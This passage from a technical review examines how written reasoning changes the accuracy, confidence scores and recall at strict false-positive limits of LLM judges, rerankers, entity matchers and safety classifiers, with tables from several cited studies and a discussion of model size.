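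The gains from the explanations did not require coherent reasoning. Shuffling the words made almost no difference when the explanations came after the label, but severely hurt performance when they came before it, because the model had to write the jumbled text and then base its answer on it. Wadhwa and colleagues got similar gains from a small number of key words that linked the question to the answer, but almost none from words chosen only for their general similarity in meaning. The explanations therefore seem to work by pointing the model to the parts of the input that matter.

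In *Learning from Natural Language Explanations for Generalizable Entity Matching*, Wadhwa, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) used record matching as a test on real pairs. They trained Flan-T5-base, a small Google model, to output "match" or "no match" followed by a short explanation, using training explanations written by a larger model. In one explanation, two listings both describe Air Jordans, but one is the "Laney" version and the other the "Motorsports" version. The researchers then tested the model on data unlike its training data, such as shoes after training on computers.

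The paper's main reported gain is 10.85 F1 points out of domain, which agrees with the average for three tests in which the model trained on several product categories and then matched listings from other shops. Over all 28 combinations of training and test data, the average gain was larger, about 14.5 points, from 59 to 74. The gain was largest when the test records had different fields from the training records. For example, the model trained on music records and tested on software listings improved from 21.3 to 44.6, which is still too low to be useful.

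Wadhwa and colleagues altered the explanations to see what the matcher had learned from them. Average F1 on the same tests was about 70 when they deleted half of each explanation or replaced half of its tokens with blanks. It was about 65 when they used one generic sentence per dataset, such as one saying that the match depends on brand, size and colour, and 58 when they used random words. Most of the benefit therefore depended on details of the particular pair. As with the commonsense questions, the explanations did not have to be grammatical.

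Training with explanations also made the matcher more sensitive to small differences. The researchers took 300 matching pairs and changed a detail in one record of each, such as a flash drive's capacity from 128 GB to 32 GB. The matcher trained only on labels correctly changed its verdict for 71 pairs. The one trained with explanations did so for 164, but still accepted the other 136 as matches. These results show that training on explanations can help even if the matcher doesn't write them when it is used. They don't show that giving the label first works better for records, because the researchers did not train a matcher to explain first.

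*TFRank* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested a different form of this idea on rerankers. It trained small models on examples with and without reasoning, with a switch in the prompt so that they learned both ways of answering. The training data also included relevance grades and tasks that compared several passages. The 0.6B model scored 18.3 on BRIGHT with reasoning switched off and 9.5 with it on. Removing the reasoning examples from training lowered the score with reasoning off to 16.3, so they appear to have helped even though the model wrote no reasoning in that test. Removing the grades or the comparison tasks lowered the score by about as much, and the gain from reasoning examples was only two points on one small model.

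Chen and colleagues report a less favourable result for a Qwen3-8B model trained to write a label, then its reasoning, then the label again. Ranking passages by the first label scored 72.7 on DL19 and 22.0 on BRIGHT, while ranking them by the second scored 68.2 and 19.5, even though the two labels always agreed. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reasoning between the labels. Repeating the label may also contribute, since a model that has already written "true" can copy it with near certainty, which would push the second score towards an extreme whatever the reasoning contained.

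The first label in that experiment also tests reasoning as a training signal, because it comes from a model trained to give its verdict first and then explain it. An ordinary direct model of the same size scored 71.2 on DL19 and 23.5 on BRIGHT. The model trained with explanations did slightly better on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other, and both differences are small enough to be chance. The large gains in record matching came from a much smaller model on unfamiliar data, and no study has yet shown gains of that size for a large reranker.

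## What reasoning does to confidence scores and strict thresholds

Polarized scores made reasoning rerankers worse at ordering passages. They cause a related problem for users who must keep false alarms under a strict limit. Reasoning can make a model more accurate overall, yet the model may catch fewer of the pairs these users want to find within that limit.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 matching pairs and 1,000 non-matching ones. It gives the same high score to 970 matches and 30 non-matches, and the same low score to the rest. Its accuracy is 97%. A user with a 1% limit on the false positive rate can accept at most ten false positives, but any threshold that includes the high score produces at least thirty. The user must therefore set the threshold above the high score, which reduces recall from 97% to zero.

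Real scores rarely tie exactly, but they can be so close together that their order means little. If the order within the high group were random, a threshold that let through ten of the thirty non-matches would also let through about a third of the matches, for a recall of 32%. A model with an accuracy of only 85% could still reach a recall of 60% at the same limit, if 600 of its matches scored higher than all but ten non-matches.

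A bare yes or no is the extreme case because it has only two values, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves bare verdicts out of its main results. It instead uses the probability of "yes", calculated like R but adding together the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict.

### Answers checked against their sources

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on a true pair task. The model receives a question, a source text and an answer, and judges whether the source supports the answer. The positive label is "unsupported", so recall is the share of unsupported answers that the model flags, and a false positive is a supported answer that it flags. In a chatbot, each false positive could make the system rewrite a good answer while the user waits.

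The researchers tested ten models on HaluBench, a collection of six datasets, with reasoning on and off. In both modes, they filled in the start of the output, up to the verdict, and compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. With reasoning on, they did this after the model had finished reasoning. They measured accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5, then raised the threshold until the model flagged no more than 1% of the sound answers. The table gives percentages for seven of the models.

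| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Lynx-70B | 76.4 | 86.5 | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.2 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7 | 83.8 | 51.0 | 32.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.4 | 85.0 | 51.3 | 35.0 |
| K2-Think | 83.1 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 |

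The Lynx models are versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned for this task, and the last three models reason by default. Reasoning raised accuracy for nine of the ten models and lowered recall at the 1% limit for all ten. (Lynx-70B's published recall figures on one dataset, FinanceBench, are identical to Lynx-8B's, probably by mistake, so its averages are approximate.)

The loss shrinks quickly as the limit loosens. With a 3% limit, Lynx-8B caught 53.8% of unsupported answers without reasoning and 53.0% with it. At 5%, it caught slightly more with reasoning, and at 15% it caught 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without. A user who can tolerate one false alarm in twenty sound answers would have little reason to turn this model's reasoning off, except to save compute.

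These averages weight each dataset by its size, so they depend heavily on HaluEval, which makes up about two thirds of the items. If all six datasets count equally, QwQ-32B's recall falls only from 29.7% to 28.8%, and the DeepSeek model's stays at about 30%, but Lynx-8B's still falls from 32.5% to 22.7%. So the evidence for a general loss on this task is stronger for the fine-tuned Lynx-8B than for the models that reason by default.

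### The larger drop in safety classification

Chegini and colleagues found a bigger effect when models labelled text as safe or unsafe. In four of the nine test sets, the models judged a single user message. In the other five, they saw the message and a chatbot's response, but judged only whether the response was safe. These results are therefore less direct evidence about pair judgements.

Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on safety labels with written reasoning, was more accurate when it reasoned (80.6%) than when it answered directly (76.9%). But reasoning lowered its recall at the 1% limit from 40.0% to 13.8%, and recall was lower on all nine test sets.

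When many responses share the top score, a strict threshold can miss almost all the unsafe ones, as happened on HarmBench, one of the sets of chatbot responses. At the usual threshold, the reasoning model caught 89.0% of the unsafe responses but also flagged 44.1% of the safe ones. With a limit of 5% on the share of safe responses flagged, it caught only 0.4% of the unsafe ones, while the direct model caught 52.7%.

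Fine-tuning accounts for much of this gap. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's recall at 1% was 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it. Training on written reasoning may have made the model more confident in whatever its text concluded. But QwQ-32B had no safety fine-tuning, and reasoning still cut its recall from 31.7% to 8.1%.

### Watching the probability rise

To find out where the extreme scores come from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and read the probability of each label, much as Jiang and colleagues did after each step on their medical questions. In one example, Llama-3-8B initially gave a user's harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe. As it reasoned, the probability rose to 99%, and the model wrongly judged the message unsafe.

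That example concerns a single text, but the average probability also rose when the same model checked answers against sources. These averages include only cases that ended in a false alarm, which requires a final probability above 0.5, so some rise was likely whatever the general effect of reasoning. In fact, reasoning corrected 705 of Llama-3-8B's 1,095 false alarms on the safety task and added only 63. The remaining false alarms cause problems at strict thresholds because their scores end up close to those of the clearest true positives.

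*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) gives better evidence that reasoning itself inflates confidence. In models that answer questions about images, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate during reasoning whether that answer was right or wrong. The paper attributes this to the reasoning usually reaching a conclusion before the model writes its answer. A high probability then mainly shows that the answer agrees with the text before it. In the notation used earlier, the model is computing P(y | x, r) for a text r that already contains y.

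They tested this by blanking out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and measuring the answer's probability again. The answer stayed the same, so accuracy could not change. They scored how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This experiment would be harder to run on yes-or-no verdicts, because reasoning can reach a "yes" without using the word.

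Length does not explain the inflation. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, probably because the models wrote more about difficult questions.

Near-certain verdicts also appear when models check claims against sources. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis before each verdict. On each of the three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. A randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 52% of the time on one dataset, 51% on another and 37% on the third. Chance would be 50%. The study did not test direct answers for comparison, and the researchers link the extreme probabilities to the fixed output format, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

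The analyses contained better clues to whether a verdict was correct. Qi and colleagues measured features such as the share of reasoning steps that agreed with the verdict, and fitted a small statistical model to combine them. This model gave a correct verdict a higher confidence score than a wrong one 72% to 91% of the time. A judge may give a verdict with near certainty even when its reasoning mentions a serious problem, as the reranker did with the passage about jammed fingers. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring confidence only over the reasoning because the answer mostly repeats the reasoning's conclusion.

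Reading the text may also be the only option. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did not return token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models returned them only with reasoning turned off.

### Exceptions and remedies

Reasoning can improve recall at a strict limit if it removes enough false alarms. On CovidQA, one of the answer-checking datasets, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues point out that the model flagged only 2.4% of sound answers at the usual threshold, so a stricter threshold had to exclude relatively few false alarms to meet the limit. K2-Think and the DeepSeek model also gained more than 35 points on this dataset, but Lynx-8B, which had a false positive rate of 4.2%, fell from 68.8% to 57.4%. CovidQA has only about 500 sound answers, so a 1% limit allows about five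 false alarms, and a few unusual items can change the result substantially.

Averaging the scores from both modes was the most successful remedy. Suppose reasoning gives an unsupported answer and a sound one the same score of 0.999, while direct scoring gives the unsupported answer 0.9 and the sound one 0.3. The averages are about 0.95 and 0.65, which separates two answers that reasoning scored the same. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone.

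Averaging was less reliable on safety, where it gave the best recall at 1% for three of the five models compared. For Qwen2.5-32B, direct scores had the best recall, at 36.1%, compared with 33.0% for the average and 24.1% for reasoning, though the average had the highest accuracy, at 82.2%. Averaging also costs slightly more than reasoning alone because every pair needs both passes, whereas routing by uncertainty saves money by reasoning about only some pairs.

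Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure. Requiring 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B on one set of user messages, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Recall rose less for direct answers but generally remained higher than with reasoning. The researchers tested this only on safety, and a prompt that changes the meaning of the verdict might work differently when a model compares two texts.

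Written confidence scores worked worse than token probabilities. QwQ-32B output a safety label and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table compares recall at the 1% limit using these scores with recall using the token probabilities from the same prompt.

| Source of the score | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Reasoning improved the models' stated confidence scores, but they remained less useful than direct token probabilities. On four of the nine test sets, recall from stated confidence was zero even with reasoning. The two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly overall, but models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which creates ties that a strict threshold cannot separate. Recall also depended on the prompt. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's recall from token probabilities was 8.1% under the main safety prompt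 and 16.8% under the prompt used here.

### Using the whole distribution of verdicts

When a judge compares two answers, keeping only its most likely verdict can also discard information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared this practice, called taking the mode, with taking the mean. Suppose a judge sees two answers in both orders and gives answer A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The most likely verdicts conflict, so taking the mode produces a tie. The mean probability for A is 0.65, so A wins when the mean is used.

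The same idea works for scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and gives another answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely score, or mode, is 7 for both, but the means are 7.8 and 6.2. Across pairwise choices and both kinds of scoring, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

The mean can help only if the probabilities contain information beyond the top verdict, and reasoning leaves much less of that information. The next table covers judges that chose between two answers, with probabilities averaged over both orders. Spread is the average standard deviation of the judge's preference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Squared error is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the human preference, so confident mistakes increase it most. Each cell gives the direct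 result, then the result with reasoning.

| Judge and dataset | Spread | Accuracy (%) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 → 0.002 | 90.5 → 88.6 | 0.077 → 0.094 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.114 → 0.012 | 85.9 → 87.3 | 0.101 → 0.136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.318 → 0.215 | 68.6 → 74.2 | 0.214 → 0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.331 → 0.186 | 76.5 → 80.0 | 0.135 → 0.126 |

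On MT-Bench, reasoning made GPT-4o slightly more accurate but raised its squared error by about a third. Reasoning narrowed Llama's distribution too, but Llama's accuracy and squared error both improved. The researchers suggest that small judges struggle to compare two answers directly, so they gain more from reasoning than they lose from the narrower distribution.

Each judge wrote only one reasoning text per prompt, so the spread in the table leaves out any disagreement between texts. Sampling several texts per prompt might restore some of the spread that reasoning removed, as it did for the rerankers.

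### How calibration can improve at the same time

Some research finds that reasoning makes a model's confidence more trustworthy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy; for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. However, the published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical, which may be an error.

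The models answered factual and exam-style questions and stated their confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". On trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.2 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The ordinary Qwen model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two ranges. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models wrote. Removing the passages where the R1-trained model considered alternatives or backtracked widened its gap to 16.1 points.

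Yoon and colleagues found that forcing models to keep reasoning did not reliably improve calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), small models became slightly less well calibrated once their reasoning passed 10,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 remained well calibrated.

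Yoon and colleagues' results conflict with the results on strict limits partly because they measured different kinds of confidence. Yoon and colleagues used the confidence the model stated, which reasoning also improved in QwQ-32B's safety judgements, while the loss of recall appeared in the token probabilities. The two measures can also differ when a model judges a pair of answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), on 490 pairs, stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 points and token probabilities by 27. Among pairs where the token probability for answer A averaged 3%, A was better 31% of the time.

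But even a perfectly calibrated score can fail at a strict limit. In the example of 2,000 pairs, suppose the high score is 0.97 and the low score is 0.03. Calibration is perfect, because 97% of the pairs with the high score match, as do 3% of those with the low score. Yet recall at a 1% limit is still zero. Conversely, halving every score would ruin a good model's calibration but would not change the order of the pairs, so its recall at any limit would stay the same.

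Reasoning can improve the overall ranking of answers. With reasoning, Lynx-8B scored a random unsupported answer above a random sound one 87.6% of the time, up from 84.3% without it. Its recall at 1% still fell, because that measure depends only on the highest-scoring sound answers.

Agreement between several samples is another way to measure confidence. Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. On visual maths problems, reasoning raised this measure's score for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.345 to 0.684, while the score for token probabilities fell from 0.432 to 0.219. On photographs of pets, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, it also lowered the score for agreement from 0.525 to 0.264. They did not test agreement at a strict false positive limit. For a yes-or-no judgement, ten samples allow only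 eleven possible shares of yes votes, so many pairs would tie.

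## Comparisons across model sizes

"Scale" covers three things that usually increase together: parameter count, training (to follow instructions or to reason at length), and accuracy when answering directly. High direct accuracy limits what reasoning can add, since a model that already judges 95% of pairs correctly can gain at most five percentage points. Parameter count alone is not a reliable guide to whether reasoning helps. On the same inference pairs, reasoning lowered InstructGPT's accuracy and may have raised text-davinci-002's, though both models were probably about the size of GPT-3.

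### The 2022 threshold

Wei and colleagues tested prompted reasoning on models ranging from a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 to PaLM-540B. They found that it raised accuracy only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and were less accurate than when they answered directly.

LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, wrote out its reasoning for school maths problems. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 46% had reasoning that was almost correct, with a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. In a similar check on PaLM, increasing the model's size from 62 to 540 billion parameters fixed many of the missing steps and misunderstandings.

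This evidence came from arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks, and it did not fully carry over to judging pairs. PaLM-540B was far above the size threshold, yet a single reasoning text lowered its accuracy on most of the pair datasets described earlier, so size alone did not ensure that reasoning helped. Small models can now benefit from reasoning if they are trained to do it, as the Qwen3 judges below illustrate.

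Training has also reduced how much a prompt can help. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. "Think step by step" raised average scores by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It added about 3% for o3-mini and o4-mini, which already reason before answering, and lowered scores by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning could also make answers less consistent. With the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all 25 attempts right on 17.2% fewer questions. The questions were multiple choice, so these figures show how the prompt's value has changed but don't measure its effect on judging pairs.

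### Three small Qwen3 judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (September 2025) tested Qwen3 judges of three sizes with thinking on and off. The judges compared pairs of answers from RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders. Each cell gives accuracy without thinking, then with it. The averages weight the four categories equally.

| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
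| Hard chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |
| Average | 51.9 → 62.0 | 67.6 → 77.9 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

Written reasoning gives an average gain of about 10 points at every model size. As models get larger, however, the gain shrinks from 19 points to 1 on ordinary chat pairs, as direct accuracy approaches its ceiling, and grows from 2 points to 19 on hard chat pairs, where the differences between answers are subtle.

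The smallest judge scored below 50% on hard chat and safety pairs even with thinking, and the researchers conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of capability. Formatting failures may explain why its scores were below chance. With thinking on, it gave no readable verdict for 7% of the hard chat pairs and 4% of the safety pairs. If those counted as errors, about half of its readable verdicts were right, which is what guessing would produce.

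For the 4B judge, thinking also reduced position bias. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 83.4% to 91.3%.

The researchers estimated computation by adding the operations for reading the input to those for writing the output. Reading the input takes the same work with or without thinking, so total computation grows much less than the output does. That is why they report a ratio of 1.82 for the 4B judge, while Zhang and colleagues, who counted tokens, reported 6.3 for the same model. The smallest judge averaged 2.2 times the computation, and 4.3 times on reasoning pairs, so "under twice" holds only for the two larger judges. The increase in computation also differs from the increase in waiting time, because a model reads its input in parallel but writes one token at a time.

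The same study tried other ways to improve the 4B judge without thinking:

| Method | Gain in points | Computation, relative to a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Written scoring rubric | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Seven solved examples | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Combining several verdicts | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The figure of "more than eight times" the computation applies to the examples, which use the most computation of the alternatives because they make the input longer. A system that stores its processing of fixed examples could avoid much of this. The rubric used less computation than thinking and did better on safety, at 95.3% against 87.7%. The estimate for the reference answers is too low because it leaves out the computation Claude used to write them.

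### Removing explanations from stronger judges

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, from December 2025, covers much larger judges. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are close in quality. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. For eight of the 13 judges, the table shows the percentage of hard pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted.

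| Judge | Explanation, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 62.5 |

The researchers attribute this to capability, saying that weaker judges need the explanation and some of the strongest do as well or better without it. The full results fit that description only loosely. Among the Qwen3 judges, removing the explanation had no effect on the 4B model, made the 30B model far less stable and changed the 235B model little. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, improved without explanations. DeepSeek-V3 was less consistent than Qwen3-30B when both wrote explanations, so it is the stronger judge only by some other measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers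 with either prompt, so the shorter prompt may have removed only the visible explanation.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Across the 13 judges, those with more consistent verdicts made fewer errors on labelled pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But this correlation compares different judges, so it does not show that a particular judge became more accurate when its verdicts became more consistent.

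SAGE also tested the JudgeLRM reasoning judges. On hard pairs, the 7B version gave conflicting verdicts 21% less often than the model it started from, while the 3B version gave them 10% more often. A different judge trained from the same 3B model improved by 29%, so size alone doesn't explain the 3B version's result. The training data or method must account for at least part of the difference.

### Syllogisms from 0.6B to 235B

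Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) made the size comparison closest to an inference task in *A Syllogistic Probe*. They asked Qwen3 models, with and without thinking, whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Traditional logic recognises 24 valid forms of such arguments, but nine of them assume that the things mentioned exist. For example, "some unicorns are mammals" follows from "all unicorns are mammals" in traditional logic but not in modern logic, which allows that there may be no unicorns.

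For the other 15 forms, the right answer is yes under either system. The table covers English examples about things that exist. The last two columns show how often the models accepted each group of forms, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model size | Accuracy, modern logic | Undisputed forms accepted (%) | Disputed forms accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.5 → 60.3 | 100 → 88 | 100 → 85 |
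| 1.7B | 59.7 → 70.5 | 78 → 100 | 71 → 78 |
| 4B | 61.6 → 78.9 | 88 → 100 | 82 → 56 |
| 8B | 69.6 → 97.7 | 94 → 100 | 71 → 6 |
| 14B | 71.0 → 87.5 | 96 → 100 | 72 → 33 |
| 32B | 70.5 → 84.5 | 99 → 100 | 77 → 41 |

Under modern logic, the gain from thinking rises to 28 points at 8B and then falls to 14 at 32B. At 8B and above, most of the gain comes from the disputed forms. With thinking, the 8B model rejected nearly all of these forms, while the 14B and 32B models still accepted a third or more. Under traditional logic, thinking lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 85.5% to 64.8%. The peak at 8B therefore shows that this model followed the modern convention most fully, which doesn't mean it reasoned best.

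On the undisputed forms, the gain is largest at 1.7B and almost disappears by 32B, where direct answers are already 99% correct. This is better evidence of a ceiling effect. But the correct answer to every item here is yes, and the 0.6B model scored 100% without thinking by answering yes to all of them.

Training mattered at least as much as size. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 98.5% under modern logic without thinking, compared with 70.5% for the 32B model. The separate thinking version of the 30B model scored 86.1%. Zang and colleagues attribute the shift towards modern logic to reinforcement learning, because prompting produced only part of it and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not reliably show it. But according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Qwen3-8B, their clearest case, also acquired its thinking mode by distillation. The base model or the method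 of distillation could therefore explain why it differs from the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a related shift in everyday inferences in *Entertain, then Cancel*. A speaker says "Some boys play", and the model judges whether the speaker believes that not all of them do. Most listeners would say yes, although the sentence is logically true even if all the boys play. Thinking lowered the share of yes answers by 37 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 28 for 8B, 22 for 14B and 51 for 32B, with no steady trend by size. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some" or "or". GPT-5 did too, while DeepSeek-V4 became less literal about "some".

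Yet thinking improved interpretation of figurative language at every Qwen3 size from 4B to 32B. At the same model size, thinking could therefore help or hurt on an inference dataset, depending on whether the labels follow strict logic or ordinary usage.

### Does the gain follow a hump?

A simple account would be that very small models cannot write sound reasoning, middling ones gain the most, and strong ones already answer correctly. The earlier arithmetic shows how this could happen. If reasoning is sound with probability p and direct accuracy is d, then

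gain = 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) − d

Suppose p is 0.30, 0.80 and 0.98 for a small, a medium and a large model, and d is 0.50, 0.65 and 0.93. The gains are then about −0.5, 17 and 0.7 points. The gain rises and then falls because p increases faster than d at first and more slowly later. On a harder task, p and d could still be rising at the largest size available, and the gain might not yet have started to fall.

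The Qwen3 judges fit this account if each category sits at a different point on the curve, with ordinary chat pairs past the peak and hard ones still approaching it. *Multi-Crit* also found clear gains from thinking for 8B judges of answers about images. Larger judges gained little, and thinking may even have increased their biases. This matches the tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which larger judges had less room to improve.

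Two papers provide some evidence about why the gain might fall. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it reasoned about exam questions. Early predictions were generally more accurate for larger models, although the 7B, 14B and 32B versions were similar. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) trained models on reasoning but had them answer without writing it. They came within one or two percent of full thinking at 32B on two easier maths benchmarks, but fell as much as 30 to 37% behind at 4B on harder ones.

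Other results contradict the account, or at least the idea that today's strongest models are past the peak. On text classification, *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and Kimi-K2, a much larger model, had almost the same direct accuracy, 80.4% and 80.1%. Long reasoning added 0.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Kimi-K2. Since both models had almost equal room for improvement, the larger one must have made better use of its reasoning. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), in which models sort astronomical observations into five classes, found that thinking hurt a 4B model, made no clear difference at 35B, and added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a 397B Qwen model.

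Neither task uses pairs, but *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found a similar pattern when models matched logical formulas with sentences. Thinking gave Qwen3-8B almost no improvement but added up to six points for Qwen3-30B. In the matched reranking experiments, by contrast, direct models generally did better at every size, so there was no gain that could rise and then fall as models got larger.

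The account could still hold if these are hard tasks on which even the largest models are still approaching the peak. But researchers would then need a measure of difficulty that they could apply before seeing the results. The comparison between Qwen3-8B and Kimi-K2 shows that direct accuracy is not a suitable measure.

The idea that strong models have little left to gain holds up least well on hard verification tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), models judge records of computer-use agents, including whether an agent completed each subgoal and whether the subgoal was feasible. More reasoning effort generally improved the scores, even for strong models. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol came within 3.3 points of humans on completion. On feasibility it scored only 61.9, against 91.6 for humans, and more effort generally made its feasibility judgements worse because it overestimated what was possible.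 A strong model can therefore have plenty of room to improve and still lose accuracy by reasoning more.

Comparisons among current frontier models are also harder to interpret than those within Qwen3. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still involves some reasoning, and that the average number of reasoning tokens differed between providers by two orders of magnitude. A larger gain for one company's model may only mean that its two settings differ more in how much reasoning they produce.

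People choosing a judge often have to decide between a small model that thinks and a larger one that does not. *OSWorld-Pro* found that a smaller model at higher effort often beat a larger one at lower effort, and cost less. Among the Qwen3 judges, which option is more accurate depends on the task. If computation per token is proportional to parameter count, the 1.7B judge with thinking needs about three quarters of the computation of the 4B judge without it. The 1.7B judge is more accurate on reasoning pairs, at 86.9% against 77.1%, but less accurate on safety pairs, at 71.7% against 84.2%.
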